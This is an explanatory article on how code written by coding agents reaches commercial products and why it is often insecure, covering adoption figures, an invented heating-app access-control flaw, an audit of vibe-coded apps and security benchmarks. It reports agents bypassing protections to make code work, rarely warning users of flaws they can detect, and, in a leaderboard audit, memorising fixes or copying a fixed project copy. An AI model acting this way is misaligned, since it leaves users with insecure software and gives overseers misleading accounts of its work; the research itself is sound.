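# Shipping Code Written by Language Models: Security, Responsibility and Liability in Commercial Software

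## How code written by language models reaches a commercial product

A language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces new text or code in response to a request. Programmers first used these models to write a few lines at a time. As of 2026, the models edit whole codebases, run the code they write and return finished changes. They produce most of the new code at Google and Anthropic.

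The shipping company, which releases the software to customers under its own name, may therefore employ nobody who wrote the code that later fails, and sometimes nobody who read it. A flaw in that code can still let a stranger into a customer's account. This raises the engineering problem of how to find such flaws before release, and the moral and legal question of who should be held responsible for the harm when a flaw reaches customers.

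### How much a person reads

Ways of programming with a model differ mostly in how much of the result a person reads. A coding assistant suggests code while the developer works, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects each piece, so someone has at least glanced at every line. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the tools, instructions and permissions to do this. A person then reviews the change as a whole and may well skim it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' changes after they enter a codebase, cites a description of this shift from human-authored, agent-assisted work to agent-authored, human-reviewed work.

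In vibe coding, a person describes what the software should do and accepts the agent's code with little or no review. This requires no special tool. The same agent can give the same code to a careful engineer and to someone who just clicks "accept", and nobody can tell afterwards from the code alone which of them received it. Someone who has stopped writing code may still read it carefully. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own work. One employee reports having written no code for about five months, but that does not show how much code the employee read.

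### How much of the code models write

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public and stated in its prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, noted that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also did not state how much of the code goes into use without being revised by a person.

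In an earlier and more exact count, from May 2026, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into the production code that runs its live products. Its leaders had already publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be low, because the attribution records have gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated.

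People have publicly disagreed before about what to count when measuring how much code AI writes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that this had come true even at Anthropic.

For other companies, the best evidence is what their executives have announced. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, collects these announcements. In public projects on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, outsiders can count the code written by language models for themselves.

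| Who counted, and when | Figure | What it counts | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions" to the company's code, undefined | Montoro |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| Google, 2026 | 75% | new code that AI generated and engineers approved | *Vibe Coding* |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | code in some projects | *Vibe Coding* |
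| Stripe, 2026 | over 1,300 a week | merged changes with no human-written code | *Vibe Coding* |
| Robbes and colleagues, February 2026 | 22–29% | projects using coding agents, among more than 120,000 | *Who Finishes the Job?* |

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell coding tools, so they have a commercial reason to publish high numbers. The GitHub count comes from independent researchers, but it is a count of projects and cannot be converted into a share of lines of code. Nobody seems to have a figure for commercial software as a whole, and small firms rarely publish their own. Google's figure is the only one in the table that includes a person's approval, and it is not known how carefully that person checked the code.

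The share of code written by language models is clearly rising, but its current level is much less certain. Google's share was just over a quarter in October 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), and Anthropic's was in the low single digits before February 2025. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites an estimate that 76% of new GitHub projects have adopted coding agents. The volume of code has also grown. Developers saved about one billion sets of edits on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week. At Anthropic, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to review.

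### One change, from request to release

In this invented example, a small company sells an app that lets people control their home heating. One of its developers asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets users change the temperature and other settings of their home from the app. The developer decides what to ask for and how much detail to give. The only records of this stage are the task description in the company's tracker and, if anybody keeps it, the wording of the request.

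The agent then reads the existing files and writes an endpoint, which is an address on the company's server to which the app sends requests. It makes most of the small decisions, such as which functions to reuse and which checks to include. People made the larger decisions earlier, when the company bought the tool and the developer set its permissions. The agent leaves a session log, and the edits go into a commit, a saved set of changes with a date, an author and a short note. The note may not mention the agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, combined several methods of detection, which suggests that agents' work is not always labeled.

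The new code then goes through tests, which are small programs that run it and compare the result with the expected one. In this company, the agent writes the tests along with the feature, so it also determines what counts as working. The company's server runs the tests again and records which ones passed and which failed.

To have the code reviewed, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge code into the shared codebase, with the changed lines displayed. A colleague, the reviewer, approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Some companies also use automated review. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. The pull request records the reviewer's name, comments and time of approval, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code.

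Merging adds the approved change to the main version of the code. The developer usually does this, following company rules such as no merging until the tests pass, and the merge stays in the codebase's history. The company decides whether to release the change. A manager may approve each release, or the company may have a standing rule that sends every merged change straight to customers. Each release leaves a version number and a build log. Maintenance then continues for as long as the product does. Developers choose which bug reports to act on and whether to give the repair to an agent again. This work leaves further commits and sometimes a public security notice.

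Together, these traces would make a provenance record, which identifies the code a model produced, the tool used, and who approved the code. But at the heating company, the session log is on the developer's laptop, the approval is on the code-hosting site, and nobody saved the request.

The model developer is the firm that trained the model, and the tool vendor is the firm that sells the agent containing it. One firm can be both, as Anthropic is with its agent Claude Code. The heating company is the shipping company, and its customer is a family that uses the app in a rented flat. The landlord is a company that has no contract with the heating company, so the landlord is an affected third party.

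### The missing check

Here is the agent's endpoint in simplified Python:

```python
def change_settings(request, home_id):
    require_login(request)               # turns away anyone not logged in
    home = database.get_home(home_id)    # fetches whichever home the request names
    home.update(request.new_settings)
```

The code establishes that the sender is a user. It never compares the user with the home.

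The company numbers its homes in sequence. A stranger with an ordinary account inspects the messages his own phone sends, finds home number 20418 in them, and resends one with the number changed to 20417. The family in that home is away in January when he switches off their heating, and the pipes freeze and burst over their furniture. He also switches off a setting that tells the app to keep the household's records, and the server deletes the family's private records. The landlord company loses the rent while the flat stands empty to dry out.

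The correction takes two new lines and a small edit to a third:

```python
def change_settings(request, home_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    home = database.get_home(home_id)
    if home.user_id != user.id:          # is this the user's own home?
        return refuse(request)
    home.update(request.new_settings)
```

Security specialists call the missing comparison a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. NIST's *vulnerability*, the US standards agency's glossary entry, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Here that could be a short script that counts upwards through the home numbers. The exploit came from somebody else, after the software had been released with the vulnerability in it.

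The US non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness. The heating flaw is number 639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The key is the home number, which the user controls because their own phone sends it. Programmers also call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A CVE is a numbered public record of a specific vulnerability in a specific product. For example, CVE-2023-6897 concerns a WordPress plugin that let logged-in contributors see data they should not have seen. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page that links the two lists, shows 5,741 recorded vulnerabilities of type 639.

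Broken access control is a broader label that covers any missing or faulty check on whether a user may see or change a particular thing. It ranks first in the 2025 Top 10, the non-profit OWASP's list of the most critical security risks to web applications, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* places CWE-639 inside it. For that edition, OWASP planned to count the applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an app with one missing check counts as much as an app with fifty. It asked for test data from 2021 to 2024, before coding agents were common, so the ranking mostly reflects code that people wrote.

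People often made this mistake without help from language models. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory from US and Australian security agencies, cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files through flaws of this kind. The agencies recommend replacing guessable numbers with long random identifiers, but say these should not serve as a security mechanism. In the heating app, they would have slowed the stranger down. MITRE's *CWE-639* recommends the fix used in the corrected code, which is to check that users have the right to a record every time they access it.

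### Why the tests passed

The agent's test logs in as a user, sets that user's home to 19 degrees, reads the setting back and finds 19. Both the correct and the faulty version of the endpoint pass. A functional test like this checks that the program does what somebody asked for. The faulty version does, but it also lets one user change the temperature in another user's home. A test for that fault would log in as a second user, try to change the first user's setting and expect a refusal. It would be no longer than the first test, but somebody has to think of it. For this reason, researchers who grade generated code often report both a functional pass rate, the share of tasks for which the code works, and a secure pass rate, the share for which it works and also passes security tests.

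Trying the product by hand is no better at revealing security flaws. MITRE gives the example of a few lines of code that look up an invoice. The screen offers users only their own invoices, so anyone clicking through it sees correct behaviour, but a direct request to the server can retrieve any invoice. The code even includes the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field, so it looks as if whoever wrote it was thinking about security.

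The remaining option is static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known faulty patterns without running it. The tool typically traces data from where it enters the program to where it reaches something sensitive, such as a database, and flags suspicious paths. Sources disagree about how well this works for a missing ownership check. MITRE rates its effectiveness against CWE-639 as high, but notes that it finds "some instances". Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, classes these flaws as logic errors, where a tool can parse the code's structure but has no information about its intended purpose.

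Auth0 has a commercial interest in this claim, but the heating app supports it. A tool can trace the home number from the request into the database. The same path would be harmless in an endpoint that looks up a town's weather, because anyone may ask about any town. The tool will find the missing check if the team writes a custom rule requiring every function that loads a home to check the user, but a team that writes this rule has already thought of the problem. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that no simple library or security function removes the flaw, because each use case is different. At the heating company, the rule that a home belongs to one account appeared only in the word "their" in the developer's request.

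## Why coding agents leave security holes in working software

The developer at the heating company never asked for an ownership check, and the agent did not add one. The same hole could also have appeared because the agent copied an older endpoint that lacked the check, or because it wrote the check for one endpoint in March and left it out of the next one in May. The faulty code would look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. For example, a more careful request in March would do little to stop the agent from omitting the check in May.

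### What an audit of 200 applications found

In 2026 researchers audited vibe-coded applications and tried to sort the flaws by cause. They collected 9,041 open-source applications with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions. From these they took 200 that were running on the public internet and searched them for vulnerabilities.

Raw security findings include false alarms, so the researchers checked theirs in stages. They first threw out harmless findings and minor weaknesses, such as an outdated library whose vulnerable part the application never used. An AI agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach each remaining weakness and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Finally, two of the researchers separately examined every remaining case and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. This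 left 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the 200 applications.

The audit exists in two versions with different totals. In the version with 1,186 vulnerabilities, the researchers rated about 66% of them critical or high in severity. In the other, they started from 10,517 applications, again audited 200, and found 1,471 vulnerabilities, 77% of them critical or high. Broken access control is the most common type in both. In the larger count, it accounts for 530 vulnerabilities, or 36%, and appears in three quarters of the audited applications. Cryptographic failures, such as exposed keys and badly stored passwords, follow with 304, then injection with 261 and authentication failures with 133.

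Two researchers looked for the cause of each flaw by reading the faulty code, the comments around it and the commits that produced it. Each described the cause in their own words, and they then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes. The counts here come from the version with 1,471 vulnerabilities.

| Class | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the code but not others that need it | 185 |
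| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A comment marks a security task as unfinished, and nobody finishes it | 102 |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design includes an insecure shortcut that makes the application easy to show | 237 |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The repair of a visible error weakens or bypasses a protection | 213 |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request never mentioned | 646 |
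| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a security step to the user, who does not take it | 68 |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions themselves call for something unsafe | 11 |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a function or feature that does not exist | 9 |

By class, 19.5% of the defects are memory, 30.6% objective and 49.9% knowledge. In the version with 1,186 vulnerabilities, the shares are 13.5%, 23.1% and 63.4%. The smaller total contains more knowledge defects (about 752) than the larger one (734), so dropped cases alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers either audited different applications or labelled some flaws differently. The order of the three classes is the same in both versions, but the exact shares are not reliable.

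### Requirements that nobody states

The heating flaw belongs under hidden security rules, the largest of the eight modes, but that label depends on the rest of the codebase. If the company's older endpoints had checked that the user matched the home, the auditors would have classified the same omission as incomplete change propagation.

Developers often leave such rules out of their prompts even when they know them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study of engineers who use coding assistants, calls this the prompting gap. Participants who could name common types of vulnerability and describe good practice for access checks still included none of this in their first requests, and expected to deal with security later, in review. The study attributes the gap to how companies design and evaluate the tools. They focus on functional correctness, so the engineer's part becomes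 describing what the software should do.

Requests that omit security requirements are only part of the cause, since flaws remain even when the requirements are stated. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested requests that named the weaknesses the hidden security tests would check. The secure pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 56.1% to 68.6%. Some of the remaining failures were code that did not work, but the gain is modest given that the model had been told what the tests covered.

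The other way to ask for secure code is a general reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added one sentence to each of 450 tasks, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". For three of the four models, the secure pass rate rose by 15 to 21 points. The code for most tasks was still insecure, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lack the knowledge. The reminder worked much better for some weaknesses than for others. With it, the three models reached about 50% on memory safety and file-path handling, but their rates stayed very low on information exposure and on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses it should not contact.

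The last two differ from the rest because which data to withhold, or which destinations to refuse, depends on the product and on what its owner wants. A programmer can learn how to handle a file path once, but an instruction to "be secure" doesn't include this product-specific information. In the heating app, ownership of a home is the same sort of fact. The developer could have stated it in half a sentence, and a general reminder to be secure might not have led the agent to it.

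"Knowledge defect" is also a slightly misleading name, because the models often have the knowledge. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took faulty code that three agents had just written and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. They had rarely warned the user about it unprompted. Across the five models tested, the highest rate of warnings in the closing message was 11.8%, and for three models it was zero. Asking about bugs gives the agent a strong hint and also produces false alarms, but an agent that can find the flaw when asked did not write it simply out of ignorance.

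### When "it works" is the goal

In the audit's objective defects, the agent gives up security to get something working, which goes further than leaving out a protection, as it did in the heating app. One application stored its users' access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse. A comment in the code described the method as being for a demo. When another application's login service was failing, somebody had the agent add a second login route with a fixed email address and password written into the code, and this route remained after the error went away.

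The auditors attribute this to agents being optimised to follow instructions and produce visible progress. This is an inference, since they studied finished code, not how the models were trained. Other experiments are consistent with it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on tasks explicitly about security and looked for patches that pass the functional checks but are still insecure, which they call silent failures. They confirmed 170 among 1,030 runs. In 48.2% of these failures the agent had left out a required protection, in 30.6% it had introduced a new weakness, and in the rest it had added an inadequate defence.

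One of Bai and colleagues' tasks was to repair code that built an operating-system command from a user's input, which let a malicious user insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so they passed, much as the heating app's did. The researchers ran everything on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the mechanism does not depend on the model. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared runs of the much newer GPT 5.6 Sol that had all produced working code, and found that the insecure runs less often included planning and testing aimed at the relevant weakness.

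An agent that repeatedly changes code to clear error messages may undo security protections that worked before. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, measured this for infrastructure-as-code, files that describe a company's cloud servers and their settings. They followed 5,968 attempts through up to five rounds of repair and counted the security checks that passed in one round and failed in the next. By an inclusive count, this happened in 13.8% of attempts. Most of those cases were ambiguous because one check can apply to several servers or storage areas at once, and only 3.3% of attempts contained a clear loss. The feedback came partly from a security scanner. A loop driven only by functional errors could well do worse, but Agyekum and Santos did not test one.

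A stronger model may not fix this. When the auditors replayed only five flaws of each class, a larger model produced far fewer knowledge defects but a greater number of objective defects.

### Insecure examples in training data and in the codebase

Models learn to write code from public repositories, where insecure patterns are common. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the usual argument that the easiest output for these models is therefore code that works but is insecure.

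*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined one such pattern, a way of serving files that appeared many times across GitHub. It allows path traversal, in which a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder. When popular chatbots were given a task that called for this kind of code, 76 of 80 answers were open to the attack. The number was 56 when the chatbots were asked for secure code from the start, and 42 when they were asked to secure the code afterwards. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The result doesn't show whether the chatbots reproduced the pattern because they had seen it so often or because it is the shortest way to do the job, which may also be why people wrote it so often.

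Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested the cause more directly in *Taught by the Flawed*. They trained one model on an ordinary set of code and another on the same set without the examples in which they could detect vulnerabilities. They concluded that secure training data matters for the security of the output, but that the models and their evaluation also need to improve. Filtering removes only what a detector can find, and a missing ownership check can look just like harmless code, as the heating endpoint showed.

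The codebase an agent is working on is a second source of examples. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy flaws from it. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, such as failing to check that data fits into the space set aside for it, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the safety check. When the similar code lacked the check, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

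The flaws that spread were mostly ones that applied to the task. In a separate test with web applications, nearby code with unrelated weaknesses made little difference, so agents seem to copy specific insecure practices rather than write worse code in general. When asked why they had written the code as they did, the agents cited a similarly vulnerable place in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, but the controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style, which is a normal request, made the difference larger for all five models.

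An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, showed six models either vulnerable functions or their repaired versions. The vulnerable examples raised the reproduction of flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant, and *SoK* concluded that the models had learned the habit in training. The two results may be compatible. When Sun and colleagues had agents write web applications next to insecure ones that the agents did not need to read, the effect was also small, at 3.4 points. It was large only when agents had to infer from the surrounding code how to do the task. They normally have to do this in an established commercial codebase, where they can copy a flaw that got through once into new code.

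### Decisions that drop out over a long project

The audit's memory defects concern code that was reasonable when somebody wrote it, or at least meant to become so. In one application that processes videos, the agent added a check for an access key when it built a new set of routes, another name for endpoints. In simplified form:

```python
# new routes: callers need a valid key
add_routes("/api/v1", new_routes, check=require_api_key)

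# older routes: still open to anyone
add_route("/extract-frames", extract_frames)
add_route("/transcribe", transcribe)
```

Eleven older handlers, the functions behind such routes, stayed unprotected. Somebody had evidently decided that callers should need a key, and a reader who looked only at the new code would find nothing wrong. Agents also make the opposite mistake, adding a route without a check that all the neighbouring routes have.

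The other memory defect leaves a written trace. One application signed its users in like this:

```python
def sign_in(request):
    user = database.find_user(request.email)
    # TODO: check the password once the database stores one
    log_in(user)
```

Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer. A comment in the code shows that this gap was known when the code was written. The fix had to wait for a password field, but the project moved on and the application went live with the comment still in it. In the larger count, the auditors rated 89% of these forgotten tasks as critical or high severity.

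Coding agents leave security holes partly because the model keeps no record of a project from one session to the next. At each step, the harness gives it a text, called the context, containing the request, the relevant files and the recent history of the work. A decision missing from that text has no effect on what the model writes. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that this alone can remove standing rules. Seven models that never broke a rule while it was in the context broke it in 30% of trials after a summary. Chen tested tasks such as sending emails and approving purchases, so the figure does not carry over to code, but coding agents summarise their history in the same way.

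Agents can also stop following rules that are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in long debugging sessions under eight rules, three requiring an action and five prohibiting one. Compliance with the prohibitions declined as the sessions went on, while compliance with a rule to begin each message with a status line stayed at nearly 100%. Many security rules are prohibitions, such as never writing a password to a log, and a supervisor who keeps seeing the status line may assume that the agent is still following them.

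Splitting a task into stages can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote code for hashing, which turns data into a fixed-length fingerprint. The model met the security requirements when given the whole task at once. When given the task in stages, it began with one secure method, but when later asked for a choice of methods, it added insecure ones and left out the check that should have blocked them.

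Requirements also accumulate over a long project, which can cause problems even if the agent forgets none of them. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) had agents build the same web service under progressively larger sets of rules about its internal structure, all stated at the start. For the more capable set-ups, the pass rate on functional checks was about 30 percentage points lower under the full set of rules than under the lightest. The study did not measure security. But if explicit rules make it harder for agents to write working code, they may also make agents more likely to miss an unstated rule about who owns which home.

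A commit history shows that a protection existed in one file and not in another, but not whether the agent once had the rule in its context and lost it, or never opened the first file. "Memory" is the auditors' interpretation, and it may be wrong for some of the 287 cases.

### What a hurried human team would also get wrong

The 200 audited applications do not represent commercial software well. They are open source, they still contain traces of the AI tools, and most came from a single agent, so some of the patterns may be habits of that agent. They also grew fast. The median project in the larger corpus had 8,351 lines of code and went from first commit to last in 9.8 days, which leaves little time for anyone to read the code. The 91% figure therefore applies to applications that an agent wrote and hardly anybody checked. The audit also had no comparison group of similar applications that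 people built by hand in ten days.

Human programmers would have made many of the same mistakes. Broken access control was a leading problem before coding agents were common, and programmers left "TODO" comments in unfinished code long before language models existed. Agyekum and Santos cite a study by Braz and colleagues of 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that arose from fixing other bugs. People also wrote the insecure file-serving pattern found on GitHub. Agents can recognise security problems and still create them, and some engineers likewise could describe good security practice but left it out of their requests.

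The auditors concede much of this. They argue that experienced developers also forget plans and write temporary code, but that in an ordinary company somebody rechecks the requirements, reviews the change and holds up the release. Vibe coding often removes those steps. If so, missing supervision caused much of what the audit found, and a company that keeps its reviews should see fewer of these problems.

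Some of the security holes are due to the models themselves. Hallucination is the clearest case. One application called an encryption function that does not exist, the surrounding code caught the error, and the application kept storing its secrets unencrypted. Invented functions usually crash the program and get fixed, which is probably why the auditors found only nine such cases. Losing rules in a summary is also specific to agents. Some evidence suggests that models leave out defensive checks more often than people do. The position paper *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites work by Chong and colleagues, which found that C programs written by GPT-4o lacked checks on the size of data more often than human-written ones, though GPT-4o is an older model and the exercises were small.

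The more important difference may be that a model repeats the same mistakes across products. Bai and colleagues found similar insecure solutions across frameworks that different teams had built around the same model, but could not separate the model's influence from that of the prompts and tasks. If the model is even partly responsible, mistakes that used to be independent no longer are. A model that tends to omit an ownership check can leave the same hole in every product whose developers made a similar request and did not review the code, whereas a programmer who forgets the check leaves a hole in one company's product.

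## How often generated code is insecure, and compared with what

Published estimates of how often generated code is insecure vary widely. In one collection of code that developers had received from GPT models, about 2% of the snippets contained a confirmed vulnerability. In the audit of deployed applications, 91% contained one. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) give figures between 40% and 80%.

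All of these findings can be right, because the researchers gave the models different tasks, looked for flaws in different ways and counted different things. Some researchers scan short pieces of generated code. Others attack whole generated applications. Others ask agents to add features to real projects, then run security tests that the agents have not seen.

### Scanning short pieces of code

The easiest method is to ask a model for a short piece of code and run static analysis on the answer. Veracode, a company that sells such scanning, has repeated one such test since 2025. The *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. Each task gives the model an unfinished function, which can be completed safely or unsafely, and a comment describing what the function should do. The request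 does not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result for known flaws.

Generated code passed this check an average of 56% of the time in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), compared with 55% in the first report. The series covers more than 100 models and four rounds of testing (Constantin, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest in the latest round, at 68%, while more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%.

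Pass rates varied widely by type of weakness. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% of those on choosing a safe encryption algorithm. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's log. The overall figure depends heavily on which four weaknesses Veracode chose. It would have been about 85% with only the two easier types and less than 14% with only the two harder ones. Veracode must also have calculated it by some method other than averaging the four rates equally, which would give about 49%.

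According to Veracode, the results split because a model can learn the safe form of a database query as a fixed pattern, but must follow a visitor's text through the program to handle it safely. The four weaknesses tested do not include a missing ownership check, so the heating company's endpoint would probably have passed. Veracode also checks whether the code is valid, which it now nearly always is, but not whether it does what the comment asked.

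### Attacking finished applications

A scanner's warning does not show whether anyone could exploit the code. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave models 392 tasks, each asking for a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. They tested whether each backend worked, then ran real exploits against it to see whether they succeeded.

According to Sun and colleagues, who adapted a related benchmark, some of these exploits go through the application's public interface, for example by sending a crafted file name and checking whether a private file comes back. Others inspect the application's stored data, for example to check whether it keeps passwords in plain text.

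In the first BaxBench results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working backends, at 62%. On average, BaxBench's exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Sun and colleagues note that newer models still leave vulnerabilities, but fewer of them.

A successful exploit is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work, so the true share of vulnerable programs is probably higher than the measured one. A benchmark could easily lack an exploit for the heating flaw, just as the app's own test suite lacked the second-user test. The models in BaxBench also built each backend from scratch, whereas the heating company's agent was adding to existing code.

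### Hidden tests in real projects

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with a benchmark called SusVibes. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. For each fix, they took the version of the code from before the change, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and had a model describe what the feature should do. A coding agent then had to write the feature again. The codebases average more than 200,000 lines, and the 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness.

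Zhao and colleagues then ran the project's functional tests and the security tests from the original repair. They included a task in the benchmark only if the old, flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

In one task, taken from the widely used web framework Django, the agent had to write a function that checks a password. For accounts without a usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped the fake check and returned immediately. It checked passwords correctly, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

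Of the combinations tested, SWE-agent (an open-source harness) running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code most often. Its functional pass rate was 57.0%, but its secure pass rate was 11.8%. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the secure pass rate only to 15.1%.

Hidden tests check only for the flaw that people once introduced in that feature, so they miss any other vulnerability the agent creates. They can also fail a safe solution that differs from the original repair, although Zhao and colleagues checked and rewrote tests by hand to prevent this. Because the projects are public, the repair may also have been in a model's training data.

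### The insecure share of working code

For a company that merges whatever passes its functional tests, the important number is how much of the working code is insecure. It follows from the two pass rates. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks, W of its solutions work, and S of those also pass the security tests. The functional pass rate is W/N and the secure pass rate is S/N. The number of working but insecure solutions is W − S, and their share of all working solutions is:

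(W − S) / W = 1 − S/W = 1 − (secure pass rate ÷ functional pass rate)

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports how often agents' code is functional and how often it is also secure, using an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks from 108 projects. Endor Labs sells security software for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores. In the benchmark's April 2026 entry for GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness, 84.9% of solutions were functional and 24.0% were also secure. About 72% of the functional solutions were therefore insecure (1 − 24.0/84.9).

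The formula is valid only if the secure pass rate excludes solutions that do not work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* uses the label "SecPass" for passing the security tests, whether or not the code works, and an agent that writes nothing passes all of them. Endor Labs and Zhao et al. use the same label for passing both the functional and the security tests.

A lower insecure share does not always mean a better agent, either. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, scored 62.6% functional and 22.4% secure, so 64% of its working solutions were insecure. Cursor's insecure share was higher, at 72%, but it produced slightly more secure solutions. Codex may have failed at tasks for which Cursor wrote working but insecure code. To avoid this problem, Zhao and colleagues compared models only on the tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure in 30.4% of cases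 and Claude Sonnet 4's in 18.3%, although Claude had solved far more tasks overall.

### Results for newer models

By September 2026, newer models had clearly improved on the April scores. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) compared the newest entries with their predecessors.

| Reported by | Harness and model | Functional | Secure | Insecure share of working code |
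|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Haynes | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Haynes | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Haynes | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Haynes | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Haynes points out that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 come from different companies but have almost the same insecure share, and suggests that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in either model. The table gives this some support. Opus 5 had already reached 56%, so Fable 5.1 solved more tasks without making a larger share of its working code secure.

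Small differences in these scores mean little. Each agent tries each task once, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is about six tasks. When Endor Labs repeated Zhao and colleagues' run of SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, it got a functional pass rate of 55.0% and a secure pass rate of 7.5%, compared with 61.0% and 10.5% in the version of the paper it was checking. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model version. Claude Fable 5 had a secure pass rate of 19.6% in Claude Code, while Endor Labs measured 29% for the same model in Cursor.

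Memorised answers are a larger problem. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit of the leaderboard that confirmed 182 cases of what Endor Labs counts as cheating. In 137 of them, the model had apparently memorised the published fix, sometimes reproducing long comments word for word. In another case, an agent found a fixed copy of the project among the installed files and copied the code exactly. Endor Labs removed these solutions and corrected an error in how it counted failed tests, which changed the GPT-5.5 entry from 87.2% and 23.5% to its current values.

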